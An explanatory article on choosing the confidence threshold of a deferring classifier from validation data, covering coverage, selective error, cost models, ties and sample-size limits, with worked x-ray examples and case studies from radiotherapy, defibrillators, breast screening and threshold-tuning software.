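# Choosing an operating threshold for a deferring classifier on validation data, and what feasibility constraints can and cannot ensure

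## What does the threshold of a deferring classifier decide?

A deferring classifier is a program that classifies some cases itself and passes the rest to a person or to another, usually more expensive, system. A hospital might use one to read clear-cut chest x-rays and send the others to a radiologist. Researchers have studied this approach since C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. They call it classification with a reject option, selective classification or, when the method accounts for the skill of the person who receives the cases, learning to defer.

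The classifier gives each case $x$ a predicted class $h(x)$ and a confidence score $s(x)$. A common score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. The site then picks a threshold $t$, accepts each case with $s(x) \ge t$, and defers the rest. The threshold determines only which cases the classifier answers and which it defers, so moving $t$ changes no prediction and requires no retraining.

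The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, whose features do not determine the class, from novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. Most ordinary classifiers model only how features relate to classes, so their confidence is low on ambiguous cases but can stay high on novel ones, which a threshold on confidence would then miss.

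### Coverage and selective error

Let $X$ be a case drawn at random from those the site will meet, and $Y$ its true class. Coverage is the probability that the classifier accepts the case. Selective error is the probability that it gets an accepted case wrong:

$$\phi(t)=\Pr[s(X)\ge t],\qquad R(t)=\Pr[h(X)\ne Y \mid s(X)\ge t].$$

Where some mistakes count for more than others, a loss takes the place of the plain error and the quantity goes by the name of selective risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define both quantities in this way and stress that both are unknown, since they depend on a distribution of cases that nobody has in hand. A site can only estimate them by counting. On $n$ labelled validation cases $(x_i, y_i)$ the estimates are

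$$\hat\phi(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[s(x_i)\ge t],\qquad \hat R(t)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[s(x_i)\ge t]\,\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[s(x_i)\ge t]},$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Much of the difficulty in choosing a threshold comes from the gap between $R$ and $\hat R$.

In an invented example, a classifier scores five x-rays 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and it is wrong on the two it scored 0.90 and 0.60.

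| Threshold $t$ | Accepted cases | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 0.70 | 4 | 80% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 60% | 1/3 ≈ 33% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 40% | 1/2 = 50% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 20% | 0/1 = 0% |

Coverage never increases as $t$ rises. Selective error falls, rises twice, then falls again. Each step drops one x-ray, and the error goes down if the classifier misclassified that x-ray and up if it classified it correctly. When a step drops several cases, selective error falls exactly when those cases have a higher error rate than the accepted cases had as a whole before the change.

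Above 0.95 the classifier accepts nothing, which is called full deferral. The selective error is then 0/0, and conventions for handling it differ. El-Yaniv and Wiener call rejecting everything a trivial route to zero risk, whereas *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets the accuracy at zero coverage to 0, which makes full deferral look like the worst setting. A site that uses a program to compare settings has to know which convention the program follows.

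The risk-coverage curve plots selective error against coverage, with one operating point for every $t$. It tends to be smoother on large samples than in the table above. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Fastino Labs about its own model for choosing among listed answers, reports such a trade-off on a benchmark sample. The model errs on 18.5% of answers when all are accepted. At $t=0.8$, coverage is 67.9% and selective error is 5.0%; at $t=0.9$, they are 56.0% and 2.6%. The 11.9% of answers between those two thresholds therefore have an error rate of about 16%, more than three times the average among the answers accepted at 0.8, so deferring them lowers the selective error.

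Rabanser and Papernot compare the curve with the best possible one, which comes from a perfect ranking that puts every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of all cases, a perfect ranking gives zero selective error at any coverage up to $a$, and $1-a/c$ at a coverage $c$ above that. The classifier is right on 60% of the five x-rays, so a perfect ranking would give no errors at 60% coverage, where the actual scores give a selective error of 33%. Real scores usually cannot reach this bound, because some cases are ambiguous to any observer.

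Selective error usually falls with $t$ on the whole population, but it can rise inside a group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five image and text datasets, and average accuracy rose on all five as coverage fell. But on CelebA, where the task is to name the hair colour in a photograph, accuracy in the worst-off group fell, because the classifier was more likely to be wrong about that group's photographs when it was more confident.

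The explanation uses the margin, which is the confidence when the prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Suppose the margins have a symmetric distribution whose cumulative distribution function is log-concave below the mean, as a bell curve's is. Then raising $t$ steadily improves accuracy if the classifier is right at least half the time without deferral, and steadily worsens it otherwise. Accuracy on the CelebA group started below one half. Most classifiers that anyone would deploy are right well over half the time on average, which largely explains why overall accuracy rises with $t$.

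### Three ways to state the goal

A curve contains many operating points, and a site needs a reason to choose one. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways to state the goal and derive the best rule for each, assuming that the true error probability $r(x)$ of every case is known.

Chow's cost model puts a price on everything. An error costs 1, a deferral costs $c$, and the site minimises the expected cost per case,

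$$\phi R + c\,(1-\phi).$$

The best rule accepts a case when $r(x)<c$ and defers it when $r(x)>c$. When $r(x)=c$, both choices have the same expected loss. This is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states equivalently as deferring when the highest class probability is below $1-c$. If a wrong answer costs a company 500 euros and a review costs 25, then $c=0.05$, and the classifier should accept every case with less than a 5% chance of error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and $c=0.2$, where the rule predicts "positive" when the probability of that class exceeds 0.8, predicts "negative" when it is below 0.2, and defers in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so it is enough to know which side of the threshold a case falls on.

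The weak spot is $c$. Errors and deferrals may come in different units, as Franc and colleagues point out, and a hospital that tries to express a missed fracture in minutes of a radiologist's time will run into exactly this. The bounded-improvement model avoids the price. It sets a limit $\lambda$ on selective error and asks for the most coverage:

$$\max\ \phi \quad\text{subject to}\quad R\le\lambda.$$

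The bounded-coverage model turns this round. It sets a coverage floor $\omega$ and asks for the least error:

$$\min\ R \quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi\ge\omega.$$

Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of rule is optimal for all three goals. The rule accepts cases with $r(x)$ below a cut-off and defers those above it. If many cases have $r(x)$ exactly at the cut-off, it accepts a random fraction of them. Only the cut-off and the size of that fraction depend on the goal.

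For example, a classifier might face four equally common kinds of case, with error probabilities of 1%, 3%, 8% and 30%. Chow's rule with $c=0.05$ accepts the 1% and 3% kinds, for a coverage of 50% and a selective error of 2%. An error limit of 4% also allows the 8% kind, because $(1+3+8)/3=4$, and coverage rises to 75%. A site with a 4% limit can accept cases with an 8% chance of error because the limit applies to the average over accepted cases, while Chow's $c$ applies to each case individually.

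If the site tightens the limit to 3%, it can accept all of the 1% and 3% kinds and a random 40% of the 8% kind, since $(1+3+0.4\times 8)/2.4=3$. Coverage is then 60%. A site that started with a coverage floor of 60% would arrive at the same rule. If scores vary continuously, ties almost never occur, so the site doesn't need to randomize.

The argument so far uses $r(x)$ mainly to rank cases. Any score that ranks them correctly works as well, as long as the site can find the right threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) studied how to find that threshold for an already trained classifier, with a guarantee on the selective error.

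### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Authors apply the word "calibrated" to scores and also to thresholds, and the two uses have little to do with each other.

Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that the classifier is right on 90% of cases with a score of 0.9. In symbols, $\Pr[h(X)=Y\mid s(X)=p]=p$ for every $p$. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of the mismatch, is the average gap between mean score and accuracy after cases are grouped into bins by score. Allahyar and colleagues report an error of 2.0% overall for the Fastino model, with 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge tasks, so a low overall error may not hold for the kind of case a particular site sees.

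A threshold is calibrated if it was set by counting errors on labelled cases kept out of training. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses the word in this sense. Its method also handles error rates that rise and fall as the threshold increases, as in the table of x-rays, by keeping a threshold only if it and every stricter one meet the error limit. With a limit of 30%, the method rejects $t=0.70$, which has an error rate of 25%, because 0.80 and 0.90 have rates of 33% and 50%. It keeps only 0.95.

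Calibrated scores do not ensure a useful threshold. A classifier that is right on 80% of cases and gives every case the score 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold $t$ either accepts every case, with 20% error, or accepts none. More held-out data would not help find a threshold that accepts some cases and keeps the expected error on them under 5%.

A well-set threshold also doesn't require calibrated scores. If calibrated scores are squared, cases that the classifier gets right nine times in ten score 0.81, which is wrong as a probability. But squaring keeps the cases in the same order, so a site that would have used its held-out data to set the threshold at 0.90 sets it at 0.81 instead, and accepts the same cases with the same errors.

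Rabanser and Papernot note that recalibration doesn't change which cases are accepted at each coverage if it preserves the order of the scores. They tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by one constant, improved calibration but left the trade-off between coverage and accuracy largely unchanged, with a small effect possible because it can reorder a few cases. Averaging five separately trained networks reorders cases far more, and it improved the trade-off most.

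If scores were perfectly calibrated, a site could accept only cases scoring at least 0.95 and know, without searching for a threshold, that selective error was at most 5%. Real scores are at best close to calibrated, and even when calibration error is small on average across all bins, it can be larger in the top bin, where the accepted cases are.

### Which data may serve which purpose

The training split is for fitting the classifier and its score. Error rates on it tend to be too low because the classifier has adapted to those cases. The validation split, which is usually what papers mean by a "calibration set", is for choosing $t$. The test split is for measuring the chosen operating point, after which $t$ stays fixed. A site that changes $t$ after seeing the test result has used its test split as validation data and needs fresh cases for an unbiased measurement. Hendrickx and colleagues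 add that the test cases must represent the setting in which the model will be used.

The baseline method in *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2023) sorts the validation scores and sets the threshold at the percentile that leaves the wanted coverage. On a separate test set of 15,060 census records, a target coverage of 85% gave 84.6%, and a target of 95% gave 94.7%. Setting coverage this way requires only scores, whereas estimating selective error also requires labels and uses only the accepted cases.

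### Errors after deferral

Selective error leaves out the deferred cases, and whoever receives those makes mistakes too. If $H(t)$ is the error rate of that person or system on the cases deferred at threshold $t$, the error of the whole system is

$$E(t)=\phi(t)\,R(t)+\bigl(1-\phi(t)\bigr)\,H(t).$$

Suppose the classifier accepts 70% of cases at 3% selective error, and the reviewer is wrong on 10% of the rest. The system errs on $2.1\%+3.0\%=5.1\%$ of cases. If the site raises the threshold $t$ so that coverage drops to 50% and selective error to 2%, and the reviewer is still wrong on 10% of deferred cases, the system's error rises to $1.0\%+5.0\%=6.0\%$ even though the classifier's selective error has fallen.

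*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) assigns each deferral a loss equal to a fixed amount plus the expert's probability of error on that case. The best rule defers when the classifier's error probability exceeds this loss. Chow's rule is the special case in which the loss is constant. When it varies, a single threshold on the classifier's confidence is no longer optimal in general, since an x-ray that is hard for the classifier may be just as hard for the radiologist. The deferred cases are therefore likely to be harder than average for the reviewer too, so a site should not use the reviewer's overall error rate as $H(t)$ in the formula.

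## How does a site choose an operating point from its validation data?

A site chooses an operating point by trying candidate thresholds on its own labelled validation cases, discarding those that break its limits, and taking the best of the rest. It uses its own cases because a threshold that a vendor set elsewhere may give a different coverage and selective error on local ones. The procedure has seven steps:

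1. Fix the menu of thresholds, the limits, the objective and a tie-break.
2. Run the classifier on every validation case, and record each score and whether the prediction was right.
3. At each threshold on the menu, count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
4. Strike out every operating point that breaks a limit. The points left over are feasible.
5. Take the feasible point that does best on the objective, and use the tie-break if several do equally well.
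6. Freeze the threshold, along with the classifier and anything else that affects the scores.
7. Measure coverage and selective error once, on labelled cases that played no part in the choice.

Step 1 comes before any counting because a site that has seen the counts can loosen a limit until a threshold it likes passes. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) shows one way to follow this order. It studies a guard model that decides whether an AI agent's action should proceed, wait for a person's approval, or be blocked. The researchers first reported three operating points from a sweep over their test data, then reran the selection to check that they had not just picked a flattering one. They set aside part of the training data for development and decided beforehand to choose the threshold with the smallest sum of two error rates, one of which tends to rise as the other falls. They fixed the resulting threshold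 at 0.65 and evaluated it once on each of two test sets. Performance was close to the earlier results.

Step 7 is included because a threshold tends to perform better on the validation data used to choose it than on new data. In *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026), a threshold picked to meet an error target on one half of 1,000 questions missed that target on the other half in 56–67% of random splits.

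### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital has 400 labelled validation x-rays and six candidate thresholds. It requires a selective error of at most 5%, a coverage of at least 30% and at least 50 accepted cases. Of the thresholds that qualify, it chooses the one with the most coverage, taking the higher threshold if two tie.

| Threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Coverage | Selective error | Limits broken |
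|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 400 | 48 | 100% | 12.0% | error |
| 0.70 | 300 | 24 | 75% | 8.0% | error |
| 0.80 | 220 | 13 | 55% | 5.9% | error |
| 0.90 | 140 | 6 | 35% | 4.3% | none |
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 15% | 1.7% | coverage |
| 0.99 | 12 | 0 | 3% | 0.0% | coverage, number of cases |

The hospital chooses 0.90, the only feasible point. At that threshold, the classifier decides 35% of the x-rays in the validation split and gets 4.3% of those wrong. Radiologists read the other 65%.

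The threshold 0.80 would have given much more coverage, but it made two errors too many, since 11 errors among 220 x-rays would have been exactly 5%. A program can misjudge a threshold whose error rate is exactly at the limit, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), a paper on uncertainty estimates, allows a tolerance of one in a million on its accuracy target for this reason. A site can avoid the problem by comparing whole numbers. A threshold meets a 5% limit if 20 times the number of errors is no more than the number of accepted cases.

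### What a different objective would choose

Only one point was feasible, so the objective did not affect the choice. If the hospital relaxed its error limit to 6%, both 0.80 and 0.90 would be feasible. Maximizing coverage would then select 0.80, while minimizing selective error would select 0.90. If the hospital dropped the coverage floor and minimized selective error among points with at least 50 accepted cases, it would choose 0.95 and send 340 of the 400 x-rays to radiologists.

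The hospital could also drop its limits and put a price $c$ on each deferral, as in Chow's cost model. The total cost on the validation split is then the number of errors plus $c$ times the number of deferred cases:

| Threshold | Cost at $c=0.05$ | Cost at $c=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.70 | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| 0.80 | 22.0 | 31.0 |
| 0.90 | 19.0 | 32.0 |
| 0.95 | 18.0 | 35.0 |
| 0.99 | 19.4 | 38.8 |

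If each error counts as 1 and each deferral as $c$, the threshold with the lowest total loss is 0.95 at the lower value of $c$ and 0.80 at the higher one. At 0.90 the classifier accepts 80 more x-rays than at 0.95 and makes 5 more errors, an error rate of 6.25% on those 80, so moving to 0.90 reduces the loss only if $c$ is above 0.0625. Moving from 0.90 to 0.80 adds another 80 x-rays with 7 errors, or 8.75%, which reduces the loss only if $c$ is above 0.0875. The best threshold is therefore 0.90 when $c$ is between 0.0625 and 0.0875. A hospital that chooses 0.90 is acting as if one error were as bad as 11 to 16 deferrals, and it may be worth asking the radiologists whether they agree.

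If radiologists are wrong on 10% of the deferred x-rays at every threshold, the column for $c=0.10$ also gives the combined errors of the classifier and the radiologists. The total is 31 at 0.80 and 32 at 0.90, so the limit on selective error leads to one extra mistake overall. Limiting selective error and minimizing total errors can therefore favor different thresholds, although a difference of one case in 400 is far too small to act on and the radiologists' error rate is unlikely to stay constant in practice.

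*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, describes a method for choosing an oversight policy, which is a way of dividing work between the agent and people. The method estimates each policy's reliability and operating cost, and picks the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target. It then checks that policy on held-out evidence, as in step 7.

### Three ways to build the menu

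The hospital used a short list of thresholds fixed in advance. One advantage is that it can publish the results for every threshold. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026), which studies when to accept model updates if verification is imperfect, fixes four thresholds in advance, at the 50th, 60th, 75th and 90th percentiles. It reports all four rather than only the best-looking one, so readers can choose a different compromise between risk and coverage. It counts a point as feasible only if both are acceptable. One of its operating points has 41% coverage, while another reduces harmful risk to 2.3% but has only 29% coverage.

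A site can't choose an operating point from a single summary number. The area under an accuracy-coverage curve averages over coverages that the site would never use, and Rabanser and Papernot note earlier findings that it favours models that are already accurate when they accept every case.

A short menu leaves gaps, such as the hospital's jump from 140 accepted cases to 220. A program can close this gap by treating every distinct observed score as a candidate threshold. It sorts the cases from the highest score down and keeps a running count of errors, so one pass through the sorted list evaluates every candidate. With 400 x-rays, there can be up to 400 candidates.

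Suppose 40 of the hospital's x-rays score at least 0.86 but below 0.90, and the classifier is wrong on 3 of them. Then a threshold of 0.86 accepts 180 cases with 9 errors. Coverage on the validation split rises from 35% to 45%, but the error rate is exactly 5%, which leaves no margin. A search for the most coverage tends to leave little or no margin, because it will take any lower threshold that still passes. It is also more exposed to chance, since one lucky run of correct predictions among 400 candidates is enough to let a threshold pass.

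*Plug-in Losses* uses this kind of search, picking the threshold with the most coverage among those that reach a target accuracy, but it runs the search on the test samples. This is a reasonable way to compare several models at equal accuracy, but less useful for predicting the results a site would get, because the site has to pick its threshold before it knows the correct labels for the cases it will classify.

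If selective error rises and falls along the list, a threshold can pass after a stricter one has failed, so the search also needs a rule for this case. The simple rule is to accept such thresholds. With a limit of 30%, this rule would choose 0.70 for the five x-rays in the first section, instead of the 0.95 given by the more cautious method.

A regular grid of thresholds is a compromise between a short list and a full search. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* uses a grid of 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0, and skips any threshold at which the system answers fewer than 30 of the tuning questions.

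The remaining design fixes the coverage and reads the threshold off the sorted scores, as Pugnana and Ruggieri's baseline does. For a coverage of 35% on 400 cases, the threshold is the 140th highest score. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this "coverage-calibration", using "calibration" in another sense. A site can use all its unlabelled cases for this, which are usually much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

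The validation cases must be new to the classifier. *SelectiveNet* (2019) introduced a neural network with a built-in option to abstain and compared it with an ordinary network on a set of small photographs. A threshold on the ordinary network's confidence, set to give 75% coverage on the training data, gave only 64.16% on the test data. The threshold was probably too strict because networks tend to be more confident on cases they have trained on. The network with the built-in option was trained for 75% coverage and gave 80.17%.

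The paper's remedy is to reset the threshold on $n$ unlabelled validation cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true coverage is then within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the target. For 400 cases and $\delta=0.05$ this comes to 6.8 percentage points either way, and for 10,000 cases to 1.4 points.

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) also sets its threshold on unlabelled data, and aims for the lowest coverage the user allows. The paper notes that a higher coverage might do just as well, but reports that aiming for the lowest works well in practice.

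Fixing coverage does not limit selective error. In the hospital's table, selective error is within the 5% limit at 35% coverage but exceeds it at 55%. The site still needs labelled cases to measure this error, but it uses them to check one threshold rather than to pick the best of many, so a low measured error is less likely to be due to chance.

### Ties

Several cases can have the same score, for example because scores are rounded or the classifier is simple. In *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, a two-level decision tree gives four cases the top probabilities 0.94, 0.94, 0.9583 and 0.9583. A tree of that depth has at most four leaves, so it can produce at most four different scores.

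A threshold cannot separate cases with equal scores. Suppose 30 of the 140 x-rays accepted at a threshold of 0.90 have a score of exactly 0.90. If the program accepts scores of at least 0.90, coverage is 35%. If it accepts only scores above 0.90, it accepts 110 x-rays, coverage drops to 27.5%, and the hospital has no feasible point. So the site should write down which comparison it uses and make sure the software in daily use applies the same one.

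Ties also make some coverages unreachable. If the hospital wanted exactly 30%, or 120 cases, a threshold could give it only 110 or 140. To reach 120, it could accept a random third of the tied cases, as the optimal rule of Franc and colleagues does at the cut-off. Patients with identical scores would then receive different treatment, which some sites may find hard to defend. Adding a little random noise to every score has the same effect. If rounding caused the ties, storing scores with more digits is better, but that would not break the decision tree's ties. A program that searches a sorted list should consider cuts only where the score changes, because no threshold can split a block of tied cases.

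Different thresholds can also give the same validation results. With the five x-rays of the first section, every threshold above 0.80 and up to 0.90 accepts the same two cases. But a future x-ray with a score of 0.85 would be accepted at a threshold of 0.81 and not at 0.90. The cautious choice is the highest of the tied thresholds. A search over observed scores makes this choice automatically, since 0.90 is the only observed score in that range.

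### Contours for radiotherapy

Published selections often limit something other than selective error. *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours* (Moon, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies computer-made outlines of the organs near a tumour, which radiotherapy planners need to keep the dose to those organs low. A simple model gave each outline a risk score. Outlines below the threshold passed without review, and a person would check the rest.

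An outline counted as positive mainly when a dose figure calculated from it differed by more than 20% from the figure for the reference outline. The researchers considered only thresholds that sent at least 99% of the positive outlines in the validation data to review (a sensitivity of at least 99%), and chose the one with the most coverage. The sensitivity requirement limits the share of positive outlines that pass without review, whereas a limit on selective error restricts the share of positives among the outlines that pass. If positives are rare, selective error can be low even when most of them pass.

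The threshold selected on the validation set of 2,407 outlines from 40 patients was 0.1218. In a single evaluation on 5,981 outlines from 100 other patients, it gave 26.38% coverage and 98.71% sensitivity. Sensitivity was slightly below the required 99% because 12 of the 933 positive outlines passed, and the 1% allowance permitted only 9.

A bigger problem was that the coverage figure included outlines that could not be judged. Of the 1,578 outlines that passed, 544 were empty or lacked the necessary measurements. Nearly all of these were blanks that the researchers had inserted deliberately. A blank outline has no dose to compare, so it could not trigger the alarm, and it was labelled negative in the dataset. Sending all 544 to review reduced coverage to 17.29% and left sensitivity unchanged. The share of positives among the accepted outlines rose from 0.76% to 1.16%, because the same 12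 missed positives remained among fewer outlines.

No threshold would have solved this, because the blanks had some of the lowest risk scores. On the validation data, every threshold strict enough to exclude all 218 blanks also excluded every other case. A site therefore has to decide in step 1 which cases may be accepted at all, and route the others to a person before it looks at the score.

Moon and colleagues also examined an archive from the Mayo Clinic. The threshold for one of the two models there was chosen on the same data used to evaluate it, which skips step 7, and they treat those results as descriptive only.

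### A defibrillator

Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, chose an operating point by setting a minimum for one measure and maximising another. Rescuers normally have to stop chest compressions while a public defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm, because compressions distort the signal. The paper's classifier works during compressions. One network classifies the rhythm as needing a shock or not, and another checks that classification. If they disagree, the result is indeterminate, which the study scores as advice not to shock. All the networks use the same threshold, so it affects both the classifications and how often the networks disagree.

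The researchers fixed the selection rule before looking at any test results. They discarded every threshold whose worst sensitivity on validation data fell below the American Heart Association's requirements of 90% and 75% for two dangerous rhythms. They then chose the remaining threshold with the highest specificity, the share of non-shockable rhythms for which the classifier advises no shock. The candidate thresholds were spaced 0.04 apart, and the validation signals contained strong compression noise (labeled −3 dB in the study).

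The researchers first chose 0.62, which met the requirements by only 0.04 percentage points. They had counted short segments of signal, so recordings cut into more segments weighed more, whereas the test would count each person equally. After they averaged the predictions within each recording, the same rule gave 0.70 and the margin grew to 0.21 points, with no change to the networks. A hospital that has several x-rays for some patients faces the same choice, and should count its validation cases the way it intends to judge the system later.

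Lim and colleagues also tried giving each of the three networks its own threshold. This added 0.05 points to the margin but reduced coverage from 98.4% to 91.7%, so they kept the shared threshold. When they compressed the networks to eight-bit numbers to save memory, the procedure selected a threshold of 0.66 instead of 0.70, with a margin of 0.15 points. Keeping 0.70 would not have changed any pass or fail result in their tests, but they still recommend choosing the threshold again after such a change. This seems right, since even a small software change can shift the scores.

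The test involved 464 people whose recordings came from a different source. At 0 dB, where compression noise was weaker, the classifier met both requirements that the test group was large enough to assess. Its specificity for normal rhythm was 99.20–99.43%, against a required 99%. At −3 dB, the noise level used to choose the threshold, specificity was 98.43–98.67%, and the classifier failed in all six test conditions, including the one with no noise beyond the compressions. The validation margin of 0.21 points offered little protection, because even at 0 dB the standard deviation across the study's 15 train-validation splits was at least 0.6 points for every rhythm group.

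### CoDoC

Google researchers had already tested deferral tuned on held-out data in several clinical settings. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes their system, CoDoC, which leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and learns only when to use it. For each tuning case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score, and defers where the clinician is. The deferred cases can lie between a lower and an upper threshold, because scores near 0 or 1 are confident predictions.

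For British breast screening, the researchers used 12,169 cases to fit the deferral rule and about 48,600 others to choose among versions of it. They used the test set of 25,856 women only once. Compared with the usual practice of two readers and an arbitrator, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives with equivalent cancer detection, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers simulated these results on past cases, so how clinicians would behave with the system in use is still unknown.

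Tied thresholds were a practical problem here. The 12,169 tuning cases included only 243 cancers, and one American dataset had only 26 cancers for tuning. With so few positive cases, many deferral bands can perform equally well on the tuning data, and a direct search has no basis for preferring one. CoDoC smooths the distributions of scores before comparing the model with the clinician, which leaves a single best band. Smoothing and direct search gave nearly identical results on large tuning sets, but smoothing did better on unseen data when the tuning set had fewer than 1,000 cases. The site still has to choose the amount of smoothing, using another set of cases.

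CoDoC improved on three of five commercial systems for tuberculosis screening. For the other two, the researchers tested whether any rule based on the score could have helped. They let the method use up to ten deferral bands and tuned it directly on the test data. Even then, it barely improved on the diagnostic systems alone. A site can run the same check before it spends time on thresholds. If deferral brings no benefit when tuned and measured on the same cases, it is unlikely to bring any on new ones. If it does bring a benefit, that is only weak evidence that it will help on new cases, because overfitting could produce the same result.

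### What the software checks

The standard tools carry out only part of the procedure. scikit-learn's *TunedThresholdClassifierCV* tunes the threshold that separates the two classes of a binary classifier, and it never defers a case. By default it maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. It splits the data into five parts, repeatedly trains on four and scores 100 thresholds on the fifth, and then picks the threshold with the best average score. In its documentation's example, tuning lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.342. The classifier then finds 65% of the rarer class rather than 46%, but the share of its positive predictions that are correct falls from 80% to 61%.

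The scikit-learn documentation says the tuning is "potentially constrained" by a second metric, but the source code has no setting for such a constraint. The tuner picks the threshold with the highest score, and stops with an error if the classifier gives every case the same prediction. It does not check coverage or the number of cases behind a score. If the classifier is already trained, a site can skip retraining with the "prefit" option. The scikit-learn guide warns that the site must then supply data that the classifier has not trained on, and the program cannot verify this.

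scikit-fallback, a smaller library built for deferral, has two threshold tuners in *Source code for skfb.estimators._threshold*. Both accept cases whose score equals the threshold. One tries ten thresholds by default, which for two classes run from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and keeps the one with the best average score across the parts of the data. If several tie, it keeps the first on the list, which is the lowest unless the user supplies a different order. The other takes a desired deferral rate, 10% by default, finds the matching quantile in each part, and averages the results.

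Neither tuner has an error limit, a coverage floor or a minimum-sample rule, so the choice of threshold depends on the score the user supplies. If that score is accuracy on accepted cases, either tuner would choose the 0.99 threshold from the hospital's menu, where the classifier accepts only 12 x-rays and makes no errors. The score can also change with the output mode. In the library's own example, a classifier that defers one case out of six scores 1.0 in one mode, which is its accuracy on the five accepted cases, and 0.83 in another.

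A user can write the limits into a custom score that heavily penalises any threshold that breaks them, but the program applies this score to each part of the data separately. With 400 x-rays in five parts, a threshold of 0.90 accepts about 28 cases per part, so a rule requiring 50 accepted cases would rule out the threshold the hospital chose. Exporting the classifier's scores and counting the cases in a spreadsheet is simpler.

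## Why require a minimum coverage and a minimum number of cases?

A site that minimizes selective error and sets no other limit will defer almost everything. In the hospital's table, selective error is lowest at a threshold of 0.99, where the classifier accepts 12 x-rays without an error and radiologists read the other 388. Adding more candidate thresholds makes this worse. If the program tries every observed score, it can choose a threshold that accepts only the highest-scoring x-ray, which gives zero selective error whenever the classifier got that x-ray right.

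This happens partly because confident predictions really are more accurate, and partly by chance, because small samples produce extreme error rates more often. Suppose the scores carried no information and the classifier were wrong on 12% of x-rays at every threshold. It would still make no errors on 12 accepted x-rays 22% of the time ($0.88^{12}$), but it would practically never make no errors on 140. A search for the lowest measured error would therefore tend to choose strict thresholds even if they had no advantage.

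In the example, the coverage floor rules out a threshold of 0.99 because the classifier would decide too small a share of the cases, and the minimum-sample rule excludes it because there would be too few decided cases to estimate the classifier's error rate reliably.

### Reasons for a coverage floor

A deferring classifier costs money to install, run and monitor, but it saves work only on the cases it accepts. If a hospital pays 5 euros for every x-ray it submits and saves a 25-euro reading on each one the classifier accepts, it needs 20% coverage to break even, before counting the cost of mistakes. At 3% coverage, the hospital would lose money even if the classifier were never wrong.

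Reviewers also have limited time. If 100 x-rays arrive each day and the radiologists can read 70, the classifier has to accept at least 30, which is one way to arrive at the hospital's floor of 30%. But the number of deferrals varies from day to day. At 35% coverage the classifier defers 65 x-rays on average, but if each x-ray independently has a 65% chance of deferral, it defers more than 70 on about one day in eight. A hospital that cannot carry work over to the next day therefore needs a floor above 30%.

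The remaining reason is noise. If $R$ is the true selective error and $m$ the number of accepted cases, the measured error has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{m}}.$$

If the true error is 5%, the standard error of the measured error rate is 1.8 percentage points for 140 accepted cases, 2.8 points for 60 and 6.3 points for 12. The left end of a risk-coverage curve, where few cases are accepted, is therefore its least reliable part. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a study of language models that may decline to judge a scientific claim, describes such curves as statistically reliable "at moderate coverage levels".

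A coverage floor reduces this noise only indirectly, because the number of accepted cases it guarantees depends on the size of the validation split. A floor of 30% guarantees 120 accepted cases in a split of 400, but only 12 in a split of 40. With 100,000 validation cases, even 1% coverage would leave 1,000 cases from which to estimate the error. For the hospital, the floor already guarantees more than the 50 cases required by its minimum-sample rule, so the rule would have an effect only if the validation split had fewer than 167 x-rays.

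### What a floor costs

A floor can exclude the safest operating points. Without one, the hospital could have used a threshold of 0.95, where measured selective error was 1.7% instead of 4.3%. The effect can be much larger near full coverage. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network in *SelectiveNet* had a selective error of 0.32% at 70% coverage, 2.43% at 90% and 6.79% when it answered every case. Raising the floor from 70% to 90% would therefore make selective error more than seven times as high.

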